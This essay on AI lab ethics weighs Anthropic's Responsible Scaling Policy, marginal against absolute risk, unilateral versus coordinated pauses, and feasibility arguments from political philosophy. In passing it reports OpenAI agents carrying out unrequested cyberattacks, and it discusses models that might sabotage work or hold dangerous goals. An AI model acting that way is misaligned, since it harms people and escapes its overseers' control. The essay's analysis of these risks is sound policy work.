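Scores of 40 and 50 imply that a modest reform does a modest amount of good. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether it does. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that his goal is generally "to find ways to reduce risk on the margin". He led the work on the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from its models, but he writes in a personal capacity. He rejects the idea of a "logistic success curve", on which disaster is almost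 certain unless developers adopt much better safety measures than any of them is on track to adopt.

A logistic curve is almost flat at first, rises through a middle section and flattens again near the top. The effect of a small improvement depends on how steep the middle section is and how far away it is. The table gives two invented examples.

| Safety level, out of 10 | Chance of avoiding disaster, gradual curve | Chance of avoiding disaster, steep curve |
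|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.0045% |
| 7 | 73% | 12% |
| 8 | 82% | 50% |
| 9 | 88% | 88% |

Moving from 2 to 3 or from 7 to 8 adds about nine percentage points on the gradual curve. On the steep curve, the first move adds almost nothing and the second adds 38 points.

Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He fears that burdensome requirements with small benefits will distract safety staff, encourage people to follow the letter of a rule rather than its purpose, and turn others against safety work in general. His main example of the RSP's success is that it pushed Anthropic to make its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have got as far without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

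Karnofsky also describes a target that was too distant to help. The previous version of the policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He writes that the urgency of the earlier work disappeared, and that the choice seemed to be between long shots and gradual security improvements. This is one participant's account, and he wanted the policy changed, but it fits Gaus's claim that distant targets give little guidance.

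Karnofsky does have longer-term hopes, and expected that governments would find it easier to require a safety practice by law once many labs had adopted it. In Simmons's terms, the voluntary practice would be a lower peak on the way to a higher one. In the invented example, the nearby reform had the opposite effect because politicians treated it as a reason to stop. Whether a reform leads to further change or stalls it depends on politics, and an account of perfect regulation would not settle that question.

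Critics on the other side think small safety gains barely reduce the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. One reason to expect little from small gains is that an AI much more capable than its developers could find whichever safeguard was weakest, and the developers might not get a second chance. Suppose ten safeguards all have to hold, and each independently has a 50% chance of holding. The chance that all ten hold is about 0.1%. Perfecting one of them raises that chance to only about 0.2%, while raising all ten to 95% makes it about 60%.

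Safeguards can also work as layers, so that any one of them is enough to prevent harm. If three independent layers each fail half the time, all three fail one time in eight, and adding a fourth like them halves that risk. Protection against criminals who misuse a model often works this way, and each attack prevented is a gain whatever happens later. But Karnofsky himself says that the weapons danger in his example is not among those with the highest stakes. The success in that example is therefore weak evidence that small gains would help against an AI that its developers could not control.

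Small gains in safety can be valuable even if the risk of disaster drops suddenly at some threshold. Suppose disaster is certain below some safety level and impossible above it, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Each extra point of safety then raises the chance of avoiding disaster by ten percentage points, just as it would if the risk fell gradually. To show that small gains are worthless, the critics also have to show that the necessary level is far beyond what labs are now approaching. Their disagreement with Karnofsky is therefore largely about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

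Ranking labs by their precautions puts a lab at level 3 above one at level 2 on either curve. On the steep curve, though, the difference is so small that almost any other effect could outweigh it, such as the safer lab making its rivals hurry. The critics would have reason to rank labs mainly by whether they help or hinder an international halt. A lab that tested its models carefully but lobbied against a halt might then rank below a less careful lab that supported one.

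The chance of success needed to justify giving up a nearby reform also differs greatly between the two pictures. Suppose the scores in the campaign example are percentage chances of avoiding a catastrophe. On the gradual picture, the scores stay as they were, and the campaign needs a chance of success above 33%. On the steep picture, present practice and a failed campaign might both score 1, the testing law 2 and the licensing regime 90, so the campaign would need a chance of just over 1%. Someone who thought the two pictures equally likely, and the campaign equally likely to succeed on both, could average the scores and would need a chance of about 14%. If the campaign had a 10% chance of success, choosing it over the law would lower the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by 14 percentage points if the gradual picture is true and raise it by about 8 if the steep one is.

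## What a lab should do when its rivals do not comply

A precaution that works well when every lab takes it may do little good when only one does. If all the frontier developers waited three months before releasing a powerful model, each would have more time to find faults in it. If only one waited, its customers might move to a rival that had not checked its own model. Rawls's ideal theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that everyone complies, but a real lab has to work out what it owes under partial compliance.

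### Murphy's fair share

The philosopher Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues that beneficence, the duty to help others, does not require anyone to give up more than they would have to if everyone complied. He regards beneficence as a shared project, and thinks it would be unfair to make some people contribute more because others contribute nothing. On this view, Valentini's Sandra, who gives her fair share to relieve poverty while other rich people give nothing, has done all she must, though she may do more.

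The usual reply imagines two children drowning in a shallow pond beside two adults, either of whom could easily save both. One adult walks away. If the other saves one child and then leaves, on the grounds that one child was her share, most people would be appalled. The second child needs help as much as before, and the adult would only get her clothes wet. Murphy's limit looks more reasonable when doing other people's share would take over someone's whole life.

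Murphy limits how much a lab must sacrifice but leaves open what form the sacrifice takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-month pause would cost each lab $2 billion if all of them paused, but would cost a lab $10 billion if it paused alone and lost its customers. A lab that followed Murphy would not have to pause alone, but it would still owe up to $2 billion toward whatever would do the most good, such as safety research that every lab could use. Someone persuaded by the story of the pond would also reject rivals' inaction as an excuse for doing nothing, and might say that the lab owes the full $10 billion if pausing alone would save enough lives.

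Both views are about helping, but a lab may also be causing the danger. A factory that dumps poison in a river cannot defend itself by pointing out that its neighbours dump more, because each factory has a duty not to poison people, whatever the others do. Anthropic sees its presence at the frontier as a contribution to safety. Critics who think it speeds up a dangerous race see it as being like the factory, and they have no reason to accept a limit that Murphy proposed for helpers.

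### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a lab's view of its duties can change when it expects others not to comply. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This was a promise about absolute risk, the total danger that a lab's systems pose, rather than marginal risk, the danger they add to what rivals would cause anyway.

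The promise always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

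Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the promise with a different structure. The company said it made the change in response to a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party produce a bad result for all. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe as a result. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

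Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It had hoped governments would act when models reached its thresholds, but governments had moved slowly, and the thresholds had proved hard to measure. It also said that no company could implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND describes its highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

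Anthropic now keeps one list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and another of recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk reliably low if every frontier developer followed them. It calls them the "north star" for its planning and its work on public policy, but does not commit to following them if its rivals do not. The recommendations resemble ideal theory because they describe conduct that would be adequate under full compliance by the labs. But they are designed for an imperfect world that includes criminals, hostile governments and dishonest employees.

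### One row of the table

The newest version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The policy's web page, last updated on 2 December, lists no later one. A table in the policy compares the two lists for each of four dangerous capabilities. The gap between the lists is widest in the last row, on AI that automates AI research.

A company in this position could lose track of its own technology, because each generation of AI would help build the next one faster. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress has doubled in speed or the company expects it to, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to speed up progress further. Doubling means two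 years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold.

| Source of danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Make a strong argument that even teams with the backing of leading states will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models |
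| Insiders | Keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats | Make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help even a malicious employee with full access |
| The models themselves | Test its models' behaviour systematically, and test the tests | Make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

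The company also plans to publish reports on this work and have outsiders review them. But its own list consists mostly of activities, while its list for the industry consists of results. A lab could complete every security project and still be unable to show that a foreign government cannot steal its models. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own. The gap is narrower elsewhere in the table, where the company expects to meet its industry-wide criteria for simpler chemical and biological weapons, and for models that might sabotage the work they do.

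The recommended level of security depends on how many labs comply. A lab has to protect its models from the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but labs inside the regime don't need to guard against theft by one another. Each lab that joins makes the standard a little easier for the rest to meet. When only some labs comply, those labs have to meet a higher standard with less help.

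Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in its current models. An earlier report by the evaluation group METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two columns therefore now differ on how the company should behave this year.

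### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to Version 3.0 also introduced commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as long as necessary while it believes it has a significant lead.

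The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. The third is weaker. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

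Under these commitments, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that led it to change the policy. It has said since version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This leaves the decision to the company when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

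The second commitment applies only if "every" competitor is careful, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. That condition makes sense if a single reckless developer could cause the catastrophe by itself. It makes less sense if the danger comes mainly from the number of labs racing, because a few careful labs could then reduce the risk without waiting for the others. If every lab made the same commitment, they might all be careful or all be careless, and either way they would have kept it.

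### Was dropping it right?

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He begins his defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by writing that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal of such policies. METR's original proposal allowed a developer to keep going if its rivals did, as long as it openly told its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

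Karnofsky now thinks this proposal wrongly assumed that a lab would know when it had crossed a line. Anthropic strengthened its protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects labs to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and he fears that a lab that paused there alone would seem to be raising a false alarm. He can imagine a future in which pausing alone is the best way to warn people, but he does not want a company to commit to that in advance.

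This is a good argument against an automatic pause at a threshold that nobody can measure well, but a less convincing one for carrying on. Someone who cannot show that a bridge is safe usually closes it without waiting for proof that it will fall. Karnofsky replies that governments and the public do not currently treat AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe, and that one company cannot impose that attitude on everyone else.

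Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same conduct if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. But the company expects that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies, and in those cases the new rule leaves it with weaker safeguards than the old one would have.

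They consider three options the company had. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third, because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company would not keep.

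Their concerns are still substantial. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. If a company admitted in a report that the risk was too high but released the model anyway, the report would have much less effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some may now weaken theirs. Williams and Freund also suggest promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or investment for safety goals. These promises suit Murphy's view well because they would set the size of the company's sacrifice without requiring it to pause alone.

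Mowshowitz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that the "top" in Anthropic's race to the top is "still woefully inadequate". The table in the RSP illustrates this. If the recommendations for the industry are what it would take to keep the risk reliably low, then a plan that falls short of them is by definition insufficient.

No single lab can make the whole industry safe, so an insufficient plan may still be the best one open to Anthropic. But this excuses only part of the plan's shortfall. A careless rival can make it harder for Anthropic to find out whether its own models have dangerous goals, but if Anthropic cannot argue strongly that they don't, its models add to the danger from the rival's.

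### Five labs and eight points

Suppose five labs are building powerful models and together create a 10% chance of a catastrophe. The chance falls to 2% only if at least four of them stop, because any two remaining labs would race each other, while a single remaining lab could take its time.

| Labs that have stopped | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction if one more stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 points |
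| 1 | 10% | 0 points |
| 2 | 10% | 0 points |
| 3 | 10% | 8 points |
| 4 | 2% | 0 points |
| 5 | 2% | – |

Marginal risk is a poor way to divide up blame. While all five labs are building, each can truthfully say that its own exit would change nothing, so its marginal risk is zero. The five marginal risks add up to zero, even though the labs could remove eight percentage points of risk by stopping together. Once three have stopped, either of the remaining two could remove all eight points by stopping. Each then has a marginal risk of eight points, and the total of 16 is more than the entire risk.

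A fairer way to divide the eight points is to imagine the five labs stopping one at a time in a random order. The fourth lab to stop accounts for all eight points, and each lab has a one in five chance of being fourth, so its average share is 1.6 points. Economists call this average the Shapley value. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

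Marginal risk is the right measure for a lab that wants to know what its decision would change. If its exit would achieve nothing, it could do more good by, for instance, developing a safeguard that all five labs would use and that cut the risk from 10% to 9%. But it is hard for the lab to know that its exit would achieve nothing. Suppose it thinks each of the other four labs will stop with the same probability, independently of the others. Its decision then matters only if exactly three of them stop.

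| Chance that each rival stops | Chance that exactly three do | Average reduction if this lab stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.03 points |
| 50% | 25% | 2 points |
| 75% | 42% | 3.4 points |
| 90% | 29% | 2.3 points |

So the case for stopping depends heavily on what the lab expects of its rivals, and also on whether it can influence them. If its exit raised each rival's chance of stopping from 10% to 30%, the average reduction would be about 0.67 points, more than 20 times as much as if the lab had no influence. A calculation that holds the rivals' behaviour fixed leaves out this effect.

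Amodei (2026) believes that labs influence one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is his own account of his strategy, and a company gives up much less by copying a popular practice than by stopping. Still, someone who relies on this kind of influence to justify building models cannot assume that the company would have none if it stopped.

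In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Quartz (2026) reports that the company thought a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped.

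The lab's argument for continuing can be stronger than the table allows, because a careful lab's exit might make matters worse. Suppose an exit that is not decisive raises the risk by one point, because the lab is no longer there to do safety research or set an example. If *p* is the chance that its exit is decisive, stopping lowers the average risk only if 8*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, only if *p* is more than one in nine. A lab that thought its rivals were unlikely to stop would then have a reason to continue, because continuing would reduce the risk. But any lab that thinks well of itself could assume the same one-point increase.

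It also matters whether the rivals would like to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to prisoners who would each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The comparison fits labs that care only about winning. A lab that cared enough about the eight points would want to stop if exactly three others did, so it would need assurance about what the others would do. Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. If he is right that some developers would keep going anyway, assurance would not be enough to stop them.

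Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. In the example, each lab would count the risks from the other four as unavoidable, so all five would treat as fixed a risk that they jointly control. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to explain how it compares with its rivals and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total. If all five labs in the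 example did the same, they would at least report the 10%.

### Full responsibility in a nonideal environment

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic writes that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It says its own efforts are shaped by a "nonideal environment", which includes competition, limited time and resources, and immature science, but that it still takes full responsibility for its actions.

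These statements are compatible. A captain who throws the passengers' luggage overboard in a storm to save the ship may be doing the right thing and still owe them for the luggage. Competition could likewise make building frontier models a lab's best choice without making the lab any less answerable for the results. The passage therefore explains why Anthropic falls short of what an ideal lab in an ideal world would do, but does not excuse it for doing so.

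Unlike the captain, a lab might not be able to compensate anyone afterward, because a global catastrophe could leave nobody to pay or be paid. It therefore has to exercise most of its responsibility beforehand. It could do this by reporting its absolute risk candidly, accepting outside checks, and trying to change the conditions it gives as its reason for not doing better. A company that said its environment was nonideal and then lobbied to keep it that way would not be taking much responsibility.

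### Pacing by law

A law that applied to all five labs in the example could take them from the top of the table to the bottom without any lab having to go first. Amodei asked for something similar but much milder in two essays in autumn 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, argues that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

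He proposed three steps, each needing more cooperation than the last. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. They would need government support, because the law makes some forms of coordination between competitors difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Judging this step requires asking whether such agreements are actually achievable.

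In the November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. According to the details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A developer that produced a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Amodei still opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

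He also announced steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had interpreted the company's stock market filing to mean that, apart from the embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic went slightly further. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

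Lifland, an AI forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has estimated what some of these measures would achieve. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

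He estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue meanwhile. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed to 85.

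The 14 days are about a sixth to a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. If 60 days is each lab's fair share, Anthropic appears to be doing much less than its share. Murphy's principle does not excuse that, because it only limits how much more than its share a lab must do. The company could answer that Murphy measures a share by what someone gives up rather than by the number of days, and that it might lose as much by waiting 14 days while rivals press ahead as by waiting 60 days along with them. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how much Anthropic loses by the delay. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought the voluntary steps would cost little, or expected a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals as well.

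## Which alternatives belong in the comparison

Sen's method ranks the available options, but someone first has to decide which options those are, and that decision can determine the verdict. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait is long compared with a rival that does not wait at all, but short compared with an international agreement to stop.

People judge a lab against at least four alternatives. Some compare it with its rivals to see which takes the most care. Others compare what it did with what else it could have done, such as delaying a release or training a smaller model. One can also compare the actual world with one without the lab, or the present race with a coordinated slowdown in which all frontier developers hold back together. A lab could take more care than any rival and make the world safer than it would be without the lab, but still have passed over a much better choice.

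In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) considers whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at the company and resigned about three months before writing the letter, partly because of doubts about this. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable safety research and with setting precedents for transparency, but blames it for pushing the frontier forward, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and speeding up Chinese developers through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If this is right, other companies would be moving more slowly without Anthropic, so its absence would do more than leave a gap for a less careful company to fill.

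### Nirvana is not an option

One mistake is to include an alternative that nobody can have. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the American economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach". He complained that people compared existing institutions with an ideal, found that they fell short and concluded that they were inefficient. He wanted people to compare flawed but real institutions with each other. *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) explains that he was criticising a 1962 paper on invention, in which the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that free markets would invest too little in research. Demsetz replied that this did not show that a government would do better.

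Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies, and critics of labs can commit all of them. The first is assuming that the grass is greener elsewhere. A critic does this by concluding from a lab's poor testing that a government inspectorate should take over, without asking how well the inspectorate would test. The second is believing in a free lunch, as when someone describes a long pause as if no patient would wait longer for a cure. The third is assuming that people could be different, for example by proposing a plan that works only if investors stop caring about returns.

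Demsetz's objection applies to only some of those who want more than labs now offer. Developers today may be unable to prove that a powerful new model is safe, but any of them can decide not to train it. Demsetz also allowed economists to judge practical alternatives against an ideal, but he rejected treating the ideal as one of those alternatives.

People can also use Demsetz's argument to make the list of alternatives too short. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) accuses Demsetz himself of comparing too few. Two years before he criticised the nirvana approach, Demsetz had published a paper on why private property arises in so many societies. Cole thinks Demsetz examined only one institution in that paper while purporting to compare several. Similarly, a comparison between a careful lab and a careless rival passes Demsetz's test because both are real, but it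 may leave out other alternatives.

### Cannot and will not

Leaving an option out because nobody currently wants to take it is the opposite of the mistake Demsetz criticized. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. But he denies that people escape a duty because they will not do it, or even because they cannot bring themselves to.

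Estlund says that a person can do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. It is possible to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but nobody is able to do it at will, because trying does not tend to work. Estlund contrasts this with Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside. Bill would easily succeed in taking it to the kerb if he tried, and he has no phobia or illness, but he is so selfish that he cannot make himself do it. Nobody would accept this as an excuse, and it would be no better an excuse if many other people, or even everyone alive, were just as selfish.

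A lab that says it cannot pause is usually more like Bill than like someone drawing a card. If its board decided to stop training new models and stuck to that decision, training would stop. The lab might lose customers, staff and a lot of money, which might be a good reason not to stop, but it would still be able to. But a lab might try as hard as it could to make its rivals stop, or to prove that its models are safe, and still fail.

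David Wiens challenged Estlund's claim that people are sometimes able to do what they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund defended it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). This claim is easier to accept for a company than for a person, because if a chief executive cannot bring themselves to order a pause, the board can appoint someone who can.

Another of Estlund's cases resembles a race between labs. A patient will die without surgery. One doctor could operate and another could stitch the wound, but an operation without stitches would make the death agonising. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Neither ought to have acted alone, yet the patient seems to have been wronged. In the earlier example of five labs, stopping alone likewise achieves nothing, but only because the others are unwilling to stop. A lab can differ from the two doctors by being ready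 to stop if the others do, and by telling them so.

It is still not sensible to rely on people to do what they will not do. Estlund himself calls a proposal for an institution worthless if it ignores how people will behave. He discusses an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a request for a book review and write it, but will never write it if he accepts. Philosophers disagree about whether he ought to accept. Estlund takes no side, but argues that "he ought to accept and write it" does not imply "he ought to accept".

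Labs face the professor's problem when a plan has a tempting first half and a painful second half. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, and will then pause and use up its lead over its rivals on safety research. Racing and then pausing might be a good option, but racing without pausing might be worse than never racing, so the merits of the whole plan don't justify starting it if the company would not finish it. Anthropic's published commitments to delay depend on its lead or on its competitors' precautions, and CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month.

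### Ruled out, or more or less likely

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* replaces the common division of options into feasible and infeasible with two tests. The categorical test excludes an option if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature, which nobody can ever breach. The comparative test ranks the remaining options by how likely the agent would be to bring them about if it tried. That likelihood depends on soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, which make success less likely but can change.

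Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, explains that other people's motivation counts as a soft constraint but one's own does not. So OpenAI's reluctance to slow down makes a joint slowdown less feasible for Anthropic, but Anthropic's own reluctance does not, and the reverse is true for OpenAI. Silva also separates feasibility from risk. Senators can feasibly vote for an unpopular healthcare bill even if they may lose their seats. Likewise, waiting is still feasible for a lab that would lose customers by doing so.

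Feasibility also depends on who is acting and when. Silva points out that a president and a majority in Congress could change American healthcare with far fewer resources than a group of volunteers would need. One lab can't choose a coordinated slowdown, though it can press for one, and a group of governments might be able to impose it. Someone who speaks no Portuguese can't speak it fluently today but might after studying it. Similarly, labs that have no way to check one another's training runs this year could spend the year developing a way to do so.

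No law of nature prevents a slowdown, so it belongs on the list by the categorical test, and the remaining question is how likely it is. In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, Wiens offers a rival account and objects that estimates of success "if the agents try" ignore whatever stops them from trying. This matters to a forecaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab will press for a slowdown, and a 30% chance that it will succeed if it does. A forecaster should put the chance that the lab presses and succeeds at 3%. But the lab should use 30% when deciding whether to press, because using 3% would treat its own reluctance as an outside obstacle.

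Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, adds that options that are feasible separately may not be feasible together. A lab might be able to stay at the frontier or persuade its rivals to slow down, but perhaps not both. Hamlin also notes that what counts as feasible can depend on what people know at the time. In the early twentieth century, space flight seemed infeasible, although nothing in physics ruled it out.

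### A short list and a longer one

The list of alternatives can matter a lot. In an invented example, a lab is deciding what to do, and only the chance of a catastrophe counts.

| Invented example | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The lab continues as it is | 12% |
| The lab closes and a less careful rival replaces it | 15% |
| The lab presses instead for a coordinated slowdown, and succeeds | 4% |
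| The lab presses instead for a coordinated slowdown, and fails | 13% |

If the list contains only continuing and closing, the lab should continue, because 12% is less than 15%. If pressing for a slowdown has a chance *p* of success, its average risk in percentage points is 4*p* + 13(1 − *p*), or 13 − 9*p*. This is below 12 if *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%. With a 20% chance of success, for example, pressing for a slowdown lowers the risk to 11.2%. Continuing is then no longer the best choice, even though neither the lab nor its advantage over the careless rival has changed.

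The 15% can also be questioned, because it assumes that a rival would fully replace the lab. Suppose that without a replacement the race would ease and the risk would fall to 10%. If the chance of replacement is *q*, closing has an average risk of (10 + 5*q*)%, which is below 12% when *q* is less than 40%. The lab would then lose even on the two-option list. Zarkesh's doubts about Anthropic are partly about this assumption.

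The longer list still omits an obvious option, which is to continue while pressing for a slowdown. Suppose this halves the chance of success but adds no risk if it fails. The chance might be lower because rivals find it hard to trust a competitor that is still racing them. The average risk of this option is then 12 − 4*p*.

| Chance of success if the lab only presses | Only continue | Only press | Do both |
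|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 12.55% | 11.8% |
| 15% | 12% | 11.65% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 12% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 30% | 12% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

Both continuing and pressing is best when *p* is below 20%, and only pressing is best when it is above. Continuing without pressing is never best unless success is impossible. These results assume that racing halves the chance of success. If a lab at the frontier were just as persuasive as one that had stopped, doing both would always be better than only pressing, unless success were certain. If racing destroyed the lab's credibility, doing both would be no better than continuing without pressing.

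Anthropic says it is doing both, so much of the disagreement about the company is over whether its position at the frontier makes a slowdown more or less likely. CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy but lists among the points in its favour that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy. Zarkesh thinks the company's hostile view of its competitors and of China has held back cooperation. Both could be true, since a company may gain influence over politicians while losing it over rivals.

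### If it were up to Karnofsky

In 2023, while he was helping to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, Karnofsky wrote in a post that the world would pause AI development immediately if it were all up to him, but that it was not up to him. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) at between 10% and 90% if developers built very powerful AI soon and in roughly the way they were going. In a world that shared his views, governments would halt work on more capable general AI, much of the hardware for it and the algorithms behind it, and would let work resume only when it was clear how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe.

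Karnofsky was less sure about campaigning for this, because he thought it might produce only a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs but not better algorithms, and progress might then jump when the ban ended. He thought an American law that limited training runs to roughly the current scale would probably be good, even without international enforcement, but that a poorly enforced pause by executive order, which the next president would probably cancel, would be bad. He described both opinions as tentative.

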